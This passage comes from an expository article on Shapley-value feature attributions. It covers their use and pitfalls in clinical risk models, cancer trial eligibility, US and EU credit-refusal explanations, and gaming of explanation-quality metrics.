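Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, has a similar curve. In the newest records, the risk of death is highest between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre and then drops sharply. Use of continuous dialysis jumps at 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that earlier dialysis might help patients with moderately high creatinine, and they call for prospective studies. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the curve alone gives it limited support, because some patients with very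 high creatinine may have been on dialysis for years. For those patients, a very high reading is normal and doesn't indicate a new crisis.

A model that has learned this curve gives sodium a lower attribution for a patient with a level of 157 than for a patient at 148. A doctor could conclude that the patient at 157 needs less urgent treatment. Raising the sodium input for the patient at 148 would also lower the predicted risk, as if more sodium would help. A dependence plot at least shows the odd shape, and a doctor who knows about sodium can then investigate what happens at 150.

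Lengerich and colleagues use a rule of thumb to distinguish the two kinds of turning point. A valley in the risk curve usually marks a healthy range, while a hill, where risk peaks and then falls as the measurement gets worse, often means that treatment has begun. The pneumonia curve for creatinine has a valley at 1 and a hill at 3.5. Their software therefore searches only for hills, where the slope changes from upward to downward. It also tests for sudden jumps by replacing each one with a straight slope and checking whether the model then fits the data less well. To see which features of a curve are reliable, they retrained the models on 100 random resamples of the patients.

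The rule seems useful as a first filter, though it can't identify the treatment or exclude other causes. Sparse data can also make predicted risk rise and then fall. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, predicted risk falls after the age of 100, which they explain by the very small number of patients that old.

Curves also change with medical practice. In the oldest MIMIC records, the risk of death rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney function, went from 20 to 35 milligrams per decilitre. The rise is much smaller in recent records, probably because treatment improved. If a hospital kept using a model trained on the oldest records, the attributions would describe that model accurately but would no longer reflect the risks its patients face.

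### Urea nitrogen and its partners

Urea nitrogen is also hard to interpret because it acts jointly with several other features. Three of the five pairwise terms that Caruana and colleagues plotted for pneumonia pair it with breathing rate, glucose or sodium. Two patients with the same urea nitrogen level can therefore get different attributions for it.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, developed the procedure that changed the urea nitrogen curve in the intensive-care study mentioned earlier. Each pairwise term in the model is a table of scores for combinations of two features. The procedure subtracts the average of each row and column from the table and adds it to the matching single-feature curve, repeating this until every row and column averages zero. The urea nitrogen curve, from a model of deaths in the MIMIC-III records,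 changed even though training had fitted the single-feature curves first to keep single-feature effects out of the pairwise terms.

The averages depend on how common each combination of feature values is. In the earlier model of age and blood pressure, raising pressure from 120 to 160 added 0.2 to the score at age 40 and 0.6 at age 70. If three quarters of patients at every blood pressure are 40 and the rest are 70, the average effect is 0.3, but it rises to 0.5 if those proportions are reversed. For urea nitrogen, different assumptions about the population produced curves with visibly different shapes near a level of 50.

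Sometimes a joint effect reverses the direction of risk. In the pneumonia model, the joint term for age and cancer falls with age in patients with cancer and rises with age in patients without it. It is highest for the youngest patients with cancer, where it adds about 0.5 to the log-odds. The term for age alone adds about −0.25 for patients under 50. If SHAP assigns half of the joint term to age, the two contributions roughly cancel, and a young patient with cancer gets an attribution near zero for age. A doctor reading it would not learn that youth is a bad sign in combination with cancer.

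### Which cancer patients can enter a trial?

Cancer researchers have also relied on attributions near zero. Trial Pathfinder, a tool that Liu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, uses Shapley values to identify entry requirements that a trial could drop. It uses hospital records to simulate completed lung-cancer trials. Each requirement is a player in the Shapley formula, and v(S) is the hazard ratio for the tested treatment against the comparison therapy when only the requirements in S apply. A hazard ratio below 1 favours the tested treatment, so a requirement with a negative Shapley value makes the treatment look better.

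Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trial requirements for reading Shapley values near zero as proof of no effect. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* (2023) reports the study's findings. Only 30% of the patients who had received the treatments met the trials' requirements, and relaxing the requirements doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio for survival by 0.05.

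That inference holds only if the requirement makes almost no difference whichever other requirements it is combined with. A Shapley value near zero means only that the differences average close to zero. Suppose a trial requires a good kidney test result and a high platelet count, and the hazard ratios are as follows.

| Requirements applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| Kidney test only | 0.86 |
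| Platelet count only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.74 |

The kidney test raises the hazard ratio by 0.06 when added first and lowers it by 0.06 when added second, so its Shapley value is zero. Yet dropping it from the trial would raise the hazard ratio from 0.74 to 0.80.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by calculating the hazard ratio with the requirement removed and the others kept. If they want to drop several, they should remove them together and calculate it again. Liu and colleagues did this for their final set, and the hazard ratio they report for the relaxed requirements is better evidence than the individual zeros. The inference may also have been safe in their case. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* (2025) cites simulations of advanced lung-cancer trials in which the hazard ratio varied little across combinations of requirements. If every combination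 gives nearly the same result, no single requirement can matter much.

A later test on another cancer shows that the method's success also depends on many other conditions. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* applies the method to nine multiple myeloma trials, using two US databases. It adds confidence intervals from 1,000 resamples and keeps a requirement if its Shapley value is below −0.01 and it excludes at least 5% of patients. In one database, this removed an average of two requirements per trial and lowered the hazard ratio for disease progression or death by an average of 0.12.

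But the simulated trials didn't reproduce the real ones well. In five of the nine, the hazard ratio in that database was above 1 under the original requirements, although the real trial had found a clear benefit. The estimates were imprecise, with one ranging from 0.37 to 2.38. The researchers also chose the requirements and measured the improvement on the same records, which tends to exaggerate it. Missing data could have pushed some Shapley values towards zero, because patients with no recorded test result counted as eligible, so the requirement couldn't exclude them.

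The paper also wrongly states that if a Shapley value is negative, removing the requirement would lower the hazard ratio and so make the treatment less effective. A lower hazard ratio means a more effective treatment, and removing such a requirement would on average raise it. The decision rule uses the correct direction, so the error probably didn't affect the results, but a reader who relied on the explanation could draw the opposite conclusion. A requirement may also protect patients from side effects, which a hazard ratio for progression or death may not capture.

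### What doctors and developers can use

Attributions are most reliable for questions about the data or the model. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, and none had a rate between 40 and 120. The curve for heart rate looked so strange that Caruana and colleagues investigated and found that the records used 0 for anyone whose rate was normal or unmeasured. A SHAP dependence plot would also have shown the gap between 40 and 120. A single patient's attribution would not, though a doctor might wonder why a heart rate of 0 had lowered the predicted risk.

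Checking a model against medical knowledge also works well, as the asthma case shows, provided nobody assumes the doctors are always right. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) compares clinicians' estimates of risk with actual death rates for groups of intensive-care patients. The clinicians seemed to overestimate the danger of being over 80 when the patient's other measurements were not especially bad. In other cases, a group mixed patients with different risks. Among patients with a very low consciousness score, 28% of those without a breathing tube died, compared with 19% of those with one, perhaps because sedation lowers the score. A disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate whether the model, the data or the clinicians are wrong.

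Attributions can also help a doctor understand why a patient has a high predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues trained a model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The model had 3,956 features, too many for a doctor to read every curve, so the researchers listed the largest contributions for each patient. Two patients each had a predicted risk of about 93%. One had been admitted 19 times in the past year, while the other had received several cancer drugs and immune suppressants, whose contributions together raised the log-odds by more than 1.5. The predictions alone wouldn't show this difference, and a doctor would probably arrange different follow-up care for the two patients because of it.

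This is a good use of attributions because the doctor is asking what set the patient apart, and can check the answer against the medical record. Caruana and colleagues present it as a demonstration and don't measure whether doctors make better decisions with the lists. Tan and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found in a user study that people could work better with additive explanations than with more accurate ones that included joint effects, but their participants were machine-learning practitioners, who may read a plot differently from a doctor.

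The lists are much less useful for deciding what to do. The cancer drugs raised the second patient's predicted risk, but stopping them would be very unlikely to keep the patient out of hospital. A few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk of readmission, while 100 to 200 in a year lower it, because many people with that many visits are dialysis patients who already get regular care. Sending someone to the clinic more often wouldn't make them one of these patients.

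The same caution applies when a patient asks whether to lose weight. The cohort studies behind a model of BMI and mortality mostly compare different people with each other. Advice about losing weight needs evidence about people who lost it, preferably from trials that assigned some participants to try.

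## Do attributions give accurate reasons for refusing credit?

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require US lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which sets out the details, the lender must send the applicant an adverse action notice that either gives the principal reasons for the refusal or says that the applicant can ask for them. Researchers and companies have proposed using attributions to work out the principal reasons when a complex model drives the decision.

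### What a notice must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to repaying a loan. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. Listing the key factors behind a credit score, such as the FICO score factors mentioned earlier, doesn't satisfy the requirement.

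Appendix C to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reprints, covers sample forms that list common reasons, but a lender can't just tick the closest one. If it considers only bank references, for example, it should write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references".

However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. This is a problem when a factor's effect is non-monotonic. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan imagine a model that favours applicants with two to four years in their current job over those with five or more. A refused applicant who reads "length of employment" can't tell whether their time in the job was too short or too long.

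The official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average. The lender can use the average for all applicants or for those whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark.

For a scorecard that adds up points, the official method makes the same comparison with the average as SHAP with independent replacement. The earlier loan applicant with three missed payments and two inquiries had attributions of +4 for missed payments and 0 for inquiries, and the official method would also put missed payments first. So for additive models, attributions give accurate reasons in the legal sense.

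A model with joint effects has no separate score for each factor, so the lender must first decide how to divide those effects among the factors. The CFPB accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but it doesn't explain what would count as substantially similar for such a model.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB stated in a 2022 circular that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms, and it issued a second circular in 2023 on the notices that give those reasons. It withdrew both in May 2025 (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew 67 guidance documents, including these two, under a general policy against issuing guidance, without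 questioning the content of any of them. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), a government summary for small businesses, describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. The duty itself didn't change, because the circulars had only explained existing law.

A larger change followed in April 2026, when the CFPB amended Regulation B. The amendment took effect on 21 July, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). It removed the "effects test", under which a lender could break the law by using a seemingly neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. In *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB now takes the position that the Act creates no such liability.

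The amendment to Regulation B kept the duty to send adverse action notices, as the National Consumer Law Center notes in a hostile analysis, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The amendment may not last, since two groups of plaintiffs have challenged it in federal court. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced the more recent lawsuit on 29 October.

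Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the notices mainly deter this kind of discrimination. A lender that has to state its real reasons for refusing credit is less likely to use illegal ones. If the stated reasons can be inaccurate, the deterrent fails, because the lender could give a harmless reason instead.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way to find the reasons when a model has joint effects. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. It has four steps:

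1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Subtract the reference applicant's log-odds of default from the refused applicant's.
3. Divide the difference among the features with baseline Shapley values. Strongly correlated features form a group, which switches from the reference values to the refused applicant's values all at once.
4. Name the features or groups with the largest contributions.

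Grouping correlated features avoids many of the unrealistic combinations that arise when they change separately. Nair and colleagues decided against LIME because the refused applicant and the reference can be far apart, and a straight line fitted around one may be very inaccurate for the other. Their own method runs the model 2ᴷ times for K features, which they consider manageable for up to about 20 features, or roughly a million runs.

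The researchers tested the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit-card customers with ten features each. They took the range of each feature from real credit bureau data, but made up the correlations and the formula for default. Experts expected six of the features to affect risk in one direction only, so the researchers trained a neural network with monotonic constraints on those six. Its AUC was 0.797 on 5,000 test customers, compared with 0.787 for an unconstrained network. The constraints did not reduce accuracy here, though the small gain could be due to chance.

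The lender in the example refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. The reference applicant's probability is 1.6%. Two refused applicants get the following contributions, in log-odds:

| Group of features | Applicant at 29.4% | Applicant at 85.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | +1.925 | +1.785 |
| Past-due accounts and amounts | 0 | +4.476 |
| Inquiries | +1.173 | 0 |
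| Balances | +0.126 | −0.328 |
| Utilisation | +0.018 | −0.018 |
| Total difference from the reference | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The first notice would list the length of credit history and the number of inquiries. The second would list past-due accounts and the length of credit history.

Without grouping, the second applicant's three past-due features scored +1.850, +1.712 and +0.984, and would have taken three of the first four places on the list. Grouping leaves room for other reasons, but it can also change the amounts. The two balance features' contributions added up to −0.173 when scored separately, but −0.328 when scored as a group.

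That difference means the network must have joint effects of three or more features. Effects of one or two features contribute the same total whether the features are scored separately or as a group. But when three features act jointly, two of them get two thirds of the joint effect in total if scored separately, and only half if scored as a group.

Grouping features may also fit poorly with Appendix C, under which a lender should disclose bank references and other credit references separately if it treats them as distinct factors. If a model scores the number of late accounts and the amount owed on them as two features, the lender might need to give a more specific reason than "past-due accounts".

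### A high balance that lowers the score

The second applicant's total balance is almost two standard deviations above average, while the reference applicant's is almost exactly average. Total balance, scored separately, gets −0.201, although one would expect the higher balance to count against her.

The network could learn this because total balance was not one of the six constrained features. The partial dependence curve for total balance rises in some places and falls in others. As with BMI, the attribution reflects only the two end points, which here are the reference balance and the applicant's. Suppose, for simplicity, that balance adds nothing to the log-odds at the average, 0.3 at one standard deviation above it, and −0.2 at two. An applicant at two standard deviations gets an attribution of −0.2. If she paid off half of her balance above the average, her log-odds would go up by 0.5.

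A joint effect could also produce the minus sign. Nair and colleagues found that total balance and average card debt act jointly in this network, so part of the −0.201 may depend on how much the applicant owes on her cards.

A truthful notice can't list the high balance as a reason for refusing the applicant, even if a loan officer would expect it to. The accurate reasons are her past-due accounts and the length of her credit history. If the lender wants to mention the balance, it could say that, averaged over the Shapley orders, her predicted risk was slightly lower than it would have been with an average balance. It shouldn't suggest that she keep the balance high without first running the model at other balances. Those runs should also vary the past-due amounts, since paying them off would reduce the total balance.

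For an applicant near the peak of the simplified curve, total balance could be a principal reason for refusal, and stating "total balance" would satisfy the law. Most readers would take this to mean that the balance was too high, but either a higher or a lower balance would help this applicant. The official interpretation does not prohibit a lender from checking both directions and then stating which would help.

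### When two factors act together

Shanklin and colleagues use a small example to show how dividing a joint effect between its causes can leave them off the list of reasons for refusal. A refused applicant has a short credit history, high utilisation, a delinquency and several inquiries. The short history and high utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is on the record.

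| Factor | Baseline Shapley | Drop in log-odds from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help more. Suppose the applicant needs to lower her log-odds by 3.5 to get the loan. Lowering her utilisation would be enough by itself, but correcting just one of the stated factors would not. If the high utilisation were a reporting error, the notice would not prompt her to check it. A notice with four reasons would list every factor here, but when a model has dozens of features, such a notice can still leave out a pair in the same way.

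Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking factors by the last column fails when a penalty applies if *either* of two factors is adverse. Suppose a short history or high utilisation adds 8, and having both adds no more than having one. This applicant has both, so correcting only one changes nothing and each factor scores zero. The ranking would again include the delinquency and the inquiries but leave out the largest part of her score. Baseline Shapley gives the short history and the high utilisation 4 each and includes both.

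The law doesn't settle which ranking is right. Shanklin and colleagues find support for equal division if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the gap. But Congress also wanted notices to educate people. According to a 1976 Senate report quoted by Barocas and colleagues, refused applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". That purpose favours pointing to the changes and errors that matter most.

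A lender could avoid part of the dilemma by extending the Wells Fargo grouping to features that act jointly, whether or not they are correlated. The short history and high utilisation would then get 4 as a pair in the first case and 8 in the second, ranking first in both. The lender could write "short credit history combined with high utilisation" in the notice, which is accurate in both cases, though the applicant still wouldn't know whether correcting only one of them is enough. The official interpretation doesn't mention combined reasons, so a cautious lender might want a lawyer's opinion before using them.

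An audit may not catch the omission. Shanklin and colleagues prove that naming the factors with the largest baseline Shapley values always produces the notice that does best on one test of faithfulness. The test replaces random sets of the applicant's factors with the reference values and checks whether the score drops most when the sets contain the named factors. An auditor who relied on this test would rate the notice that leaves out utilisation highest.

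### Compared with whom?

The first Wells Fargo applicant was close to approval. Her predicted probability of default was 29.4% and the limit was 25%, so she was over the limit by 0.22 in log-odds. But the attributions divide up the full difference of 3.24 between her and the reference applicant, who is much safer than the limit requires. The excess that led to her refusal is only about 7% of that difference.

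Her short credit history comes first on the list and would take years to fix. Her three inquiries in the past year come second. Together they contributed 1.01 to her log-odds, and the network's response to them is nearly linear, so one fewer would lower her log-odds by about 0.34. Her probability would then likely fall to 23%, and she would get the card.

Nair and colleagues discuss several other references. A lender could use the median of each feature, the point on the approval boundary closest to the refused applicant, or the closest boundary point that can be reached by changing only features the applicant can control. They warn that the boundary is itself an estimate, and that a separate reference for every applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

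Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the boundary, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it. The first official method likewise uses applicants who only just passed. Their argument seems right, because a comparison with an ideal borrower lists every way the applicant falls short of ideal, and the lender would have accepted most of those shortcomings.

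Even so, many different people only just pass. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, show how much depends on which ones the lender picks. (Sudjianto was also one of the Wells Fargo researchers.) They simulated credit records, trained boosted trees on them and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then compared each of 2,000 refused applicants with 50 applicants who had passed by at most 0.3 in log-odds. In one version they chose the 50 at random from this group, and in the other they chose those most similar to the refused applicant, judged by how often the trees sorted the two people into the same final branch.

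The choice of reference affected the leading reason much more than errors in the model or the choice of software did. Switching references changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the data, while keeping the same references, changed it for only about 7%. Two other boosting programs gave the same leading reason as the first in 94% to 97% of cases.

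The researchers picked one applicant to describe in detail because the change was unusually large. The applicant has an account at least 90 days late, uses 53% of their available revolving credit (mostly credit cards), and opened their oldest account more than 24 years ago.

| | Random passing applicants | Similar passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Share with a late account | 54% | 100% |
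| Contribution of delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of credit history length | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference | 1.76 | 1.75 |

When the applicant is compared with the random group, delinquency is the main reason for refusal, and revolving credit is not a reason because people in that group use just as much of theirs. Everyone in the similar group has also been late with a payment, so in that comparison delinquency explains less and revolving credit is the main reason. Both columns correctly account for the gap between the applicant and the comparison group, apart from small contributions that the table leaves out.

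The random group is closer to the first official method, which averages over everyone who just passed. It also keeps a serious delinquency at the top of the list. The similar group may be better for advice, because it shows what people with a comparable record did differently. A lender could reasonably use the random group for the notice and the similar group for a separate letter of advice, as long as it sets this policy before seeing the results.

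The contribution of credit history length in the first column looks like a mistake. A history of 24 years raised the applicant's risk score, and it would come second in the notice. Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately built this into their simulation as a joint effect. Compared with a reference applicant, credit history contributes

(τ − τ′) × (0.6 − 1.7 × (u + u′))

where τ is close to 1 for a very new history and close to 0 for a long one, u is utilisation, and the primes mark the reference applicant. For someone with a long history compared with someone with a very new one, both at 53% utilisation, the result is (0 − 1) × (0.6 − 1.8) = +1.2. If both use only 10%, it is −0.26, and the long history counts in the applicant's favour.

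The effect is artificial, and real lenders may never see one like it, but it shows how badly an accurate notice can mislead. A notice citing "length of credit history" would correctly name the factor, but almost any reader would wrongly conclude that 24 years was too short.

Grouping makes this case more ambiguous. Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, limit and utilisation as one block because any two of them determine the third, so the +1.14 for revolving credit could reflect a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation. The similar applicants have about the same limit and half the balance, which suggests that the reason is high utilisation, but the lender can see this only by looking at the records.

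### What an applicant can do with a reason

An accurate reason may still be of little help to the applicant. Barocas and colleagues argue that lists of important features are useful only under assumptions that people seldom examine. One is that a person can act to change one feature without affecting the others. An applicant who is told that income was a reason for the refusal might move to a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment. If the model also scores length of employment, the lender could refuse them again, and the applicant would have had no warning because the first notice didn't list that factor.

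Another assumption is that the lender can compare changes in different features by how much each one varies in its data. A year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of extra income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. The two lenders would then disagree about which approved point is closest to the applicant. Baseline Shapley avoids this problem once the lender has chosen a reference, because it measures every feature's contribution in log-odds. But it doesn't measure how much effort a change would take, which differs from person to person.

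The model also has to stay the same long enough for the advice to work. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so an applicant who spends a year improving the stated factors may then face a different model. Barocas and colleagues mention a proposal to treat some explanations as promises, so that the lender must grant the credit if the applicant makes the recommended changes. Many lending decisions also set an interest rate, and the change that would get someone a loan at a high rate may be quite different from the one that would get them a low rate.

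Non-monotonic effects can particularly harm applicants who improve gradually. If risk rises before it falls, an applicant who moves in the right direction but stops too early ends up worse off.

Barocas and colleagues don't conclude that every reason should be something the applicant can change. A notice also serves to justify the decision, and for that purpose an unchangeable factor may be the most important one to disclose. An applicant refused because of her race needs to know that, even though she can't change it. This is a good argument against replacing principal reasons with advice. It would be better to give both, clearly labeled, because a list of the largest contributions works poorly as advice.

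### Explanations under EU law

European law comes closer to requiring a response. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". When Barocas and colleagues wrote, lawyers still disagreed about whether this right included an explanation of the individual decision.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a credit refusal in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed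 description of every step would be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The Court also suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. In the example of Shanklin and colleagues, this would mean giving the drop from correcting each factor, along with the cut-off. The baseline Shapley values of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 wouldn't provide this information. The bare phrase "length of residence", which is acceptable in the United States, probably wouldn't be sufficient either. But the Court offered this kind of explanation as one possibility, so an attribution could still be part of a lawful explanation.

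Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk AI system. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain clearly what role it played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless their purpose is to detect fraud. The right also covers decisions that aren't fully automated, so it can help a borrower whose application a loan officer refused on the basis of a score. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

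Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In the same year, however, EU legislators agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The postponement concerns the classification of these systems and the duties attached to them, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is unclear whether a refused borrower can already rely on it. Much like "principal reasons" in the United States, the phrase "main elements of the decision" also leaves open how to rank factors that matter only in combination.

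## What happens when explanations or their quality scores become targets?

US and EU law both leave lenders some freedom to choose which reasons they give for a refusal, and a lender may prefer the ones least likely to cause trouble. Applicants may try to change whatever the lender names. Researchers who develop explanation methods want high scores on tests of explanation quality.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general danger in 1975. A statistical regularity, he wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People usually quote a shorter version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, speak of a Goodhart effect when optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. They distinguish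 four varieties:

- regressional: a high score reflects both real quality and lucky errors, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors;
- extremal: the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range, but optimisation pushes cases outside that range;
- causal: the person who relies on the proxy acts on it, or on something connected to it, and this action breaks its link with the goal;
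- adversarial: other people, who have goals of their own, break the link, often because someone rewards them for a high score.

Every imperfect measure is subject to the regressional effect. Suppose a test of explanation methods adds random error that varies as much as the methods' true quality. If both follow a normal distribution, a method that scores 2 points above average has an expected true quality only 1 point above average.

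An attribution is an incomplete guide to a model's behaviour even when nobody optimises anything. The applicant who got +2 from two models with opposite slopes had this problem. Goodhart's law is the further claim that optimising for an attribution, or for a score of its quality, makes it a worse guide. A plot of the whole curve would solve the applicant's problem, but people who had seen the curve could still game the model.

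### Scores for explanation quality

Most automatic tests of faithfulness delete or change parts of the input and measure how the output responds. Two common ones come from research on text, where an explanation highlights the words that mattered most. Let f(x) be the model's confidence in its predicted class for the whole text x, and let e be the highlighted words. In the form used by Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*,

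comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(e alone) − f(x)

Comprehensiveness is high if the model needed the highlighted words, and sufficiency is high if those words were enough. (The original definition of sufficiency has the opposite sign.) For example, if a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident once the highlighted words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.3. The two scores add up to the model's confidence given only the highlighted words minus its confidence without them, so their sum can't exceed 1.

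Both scores depend on the model's output for fragments of text, which ordinary users rarely submit. Hsia and colleagues exploited this by adding a program that recognised whether a text was complete, only the highlighted words, or only the remaining ones. Complete texts went to the original model as before. For the fragments, the program returned whatever confidence would raise the scores. These are the results for film reviews:

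| Method that chose the highlighted words | Sum of the two scores, original | Sum with the added program |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The predictions for complete reviews and the highlighted words were the same with and without the program. With it, even random highlighting scored higher than LIME did without it. On a set of yes/no questions, the program raised LIME's sum from 0.16 to the maximum of 1.00.

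Other researchers designed the EVAL-X tests to catch explanations that merely encode the prediction, for instance by highlighting a full stop for a positive review and a comma for a negative one. Hsia and colleagues found simple codes that still got the best possible score.

These experiments prove that someone could inflate the scores, but they don't show that anyone had. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) gives some evidence that the link between scores and human ratings can weaken gradually. The study examined a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions and pick out the sentences supporting each answer. Seventy-five people rated ten of these systems and five artificial ones. Across successive 12-month windows, the correlation between the leaderboard's main score and the human ratings fell from moderately positive to weak, and for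 some ratings to negative.

Schuff and colleagues attribute the decline to Goodhart's law, which is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Only five people rated each system, and a 12-month window can contain only a few of the ten systems. If the later systems also had more similar scores, random error alone would have weakened the correlation.

### Measures that disagree

More recently, Shanklin and colleagues proved that two tests of faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Each can also disagree in this way with infidelity, which measures how badly the attributions predict changes in the output when the input changes.

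Suppose a clinical alert system outputs 0 if tests 1 and 2 are both normal, 0.5 if at least one of them is abnormal, and 0.9 if test 3 is abnormal as well. A patient has abnormal results on all three tests. One explanation names test 1 and another names test 3.

| Explanation | Output with only the named test abnormal | Output with the named test made normal | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
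| Test 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Test 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 |

Test 1 ranks highest on sufficiency because it triggers an alert without help from the others. On comprehensiveness, test 3 ranks highest because test 2 makes up for the loss of test 1, but nothing makes up for the loss of test 3. Both rankings are correct, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" leaves unclear what it implies about the model, so the choice of faithfulness metric has to depend on what people will use the explanation for.

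*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two measures of faithfulness for explanations written by language models. On one set of questions, the measures gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The rate ranged from 36% to 54% depending on the model. Written explanations may be harder to score than attributions, but Sarpong and Commey cite similar findings for attributions, where the method that ranks first on one measure often ranks last on another.

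Agreement between measures can also be misleading. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) examines two measures, PGI and PGU. PGI changes the features that an explanation ranks highest and gives a better score when the output changes a lot, while PGU changes the other features and gives a better score when the output changes little. LIME and SHAP also work by changing features and comparing outputs, so models built to make their explanations misleading made the PGI and PGU scores misleading as well. A good score on PGI or PGU therefore does not independently confirm that a SHAP explanation is right.

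With so many measures available, a developer who chooses one after seeing the results can often find one that favours their method. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) warns that people can manipulate these measures unintentionally, since the results also depend on settings such as how the scores are normalised.

### Approval from the people who read explanations

Asking people to judge explanations instead can mislead, because people can like an explanation that doesn't help them. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five data sets, among them real financial transactions, credit applications and maternal health records. For each case, participants saw the model's score with either no explanation or an explanation based on one of eight versions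 of Shapley values. They then decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity.

The table gives odds ratios for four of the eight versions, where 1 means no difference. For decisions and confidence, each version is compared with no explanation. For clarity, it is compared with the average explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decision | Clarity | Confidence |
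|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, independent replacement | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| SHAP, conditioning | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Baseline Shapley, zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Baseline Shapley, means | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but several raised confidence. The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects. For independent replacement, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.1. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues reasonably see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, though higher confidence does no harm by itself if people were too hesitant before.

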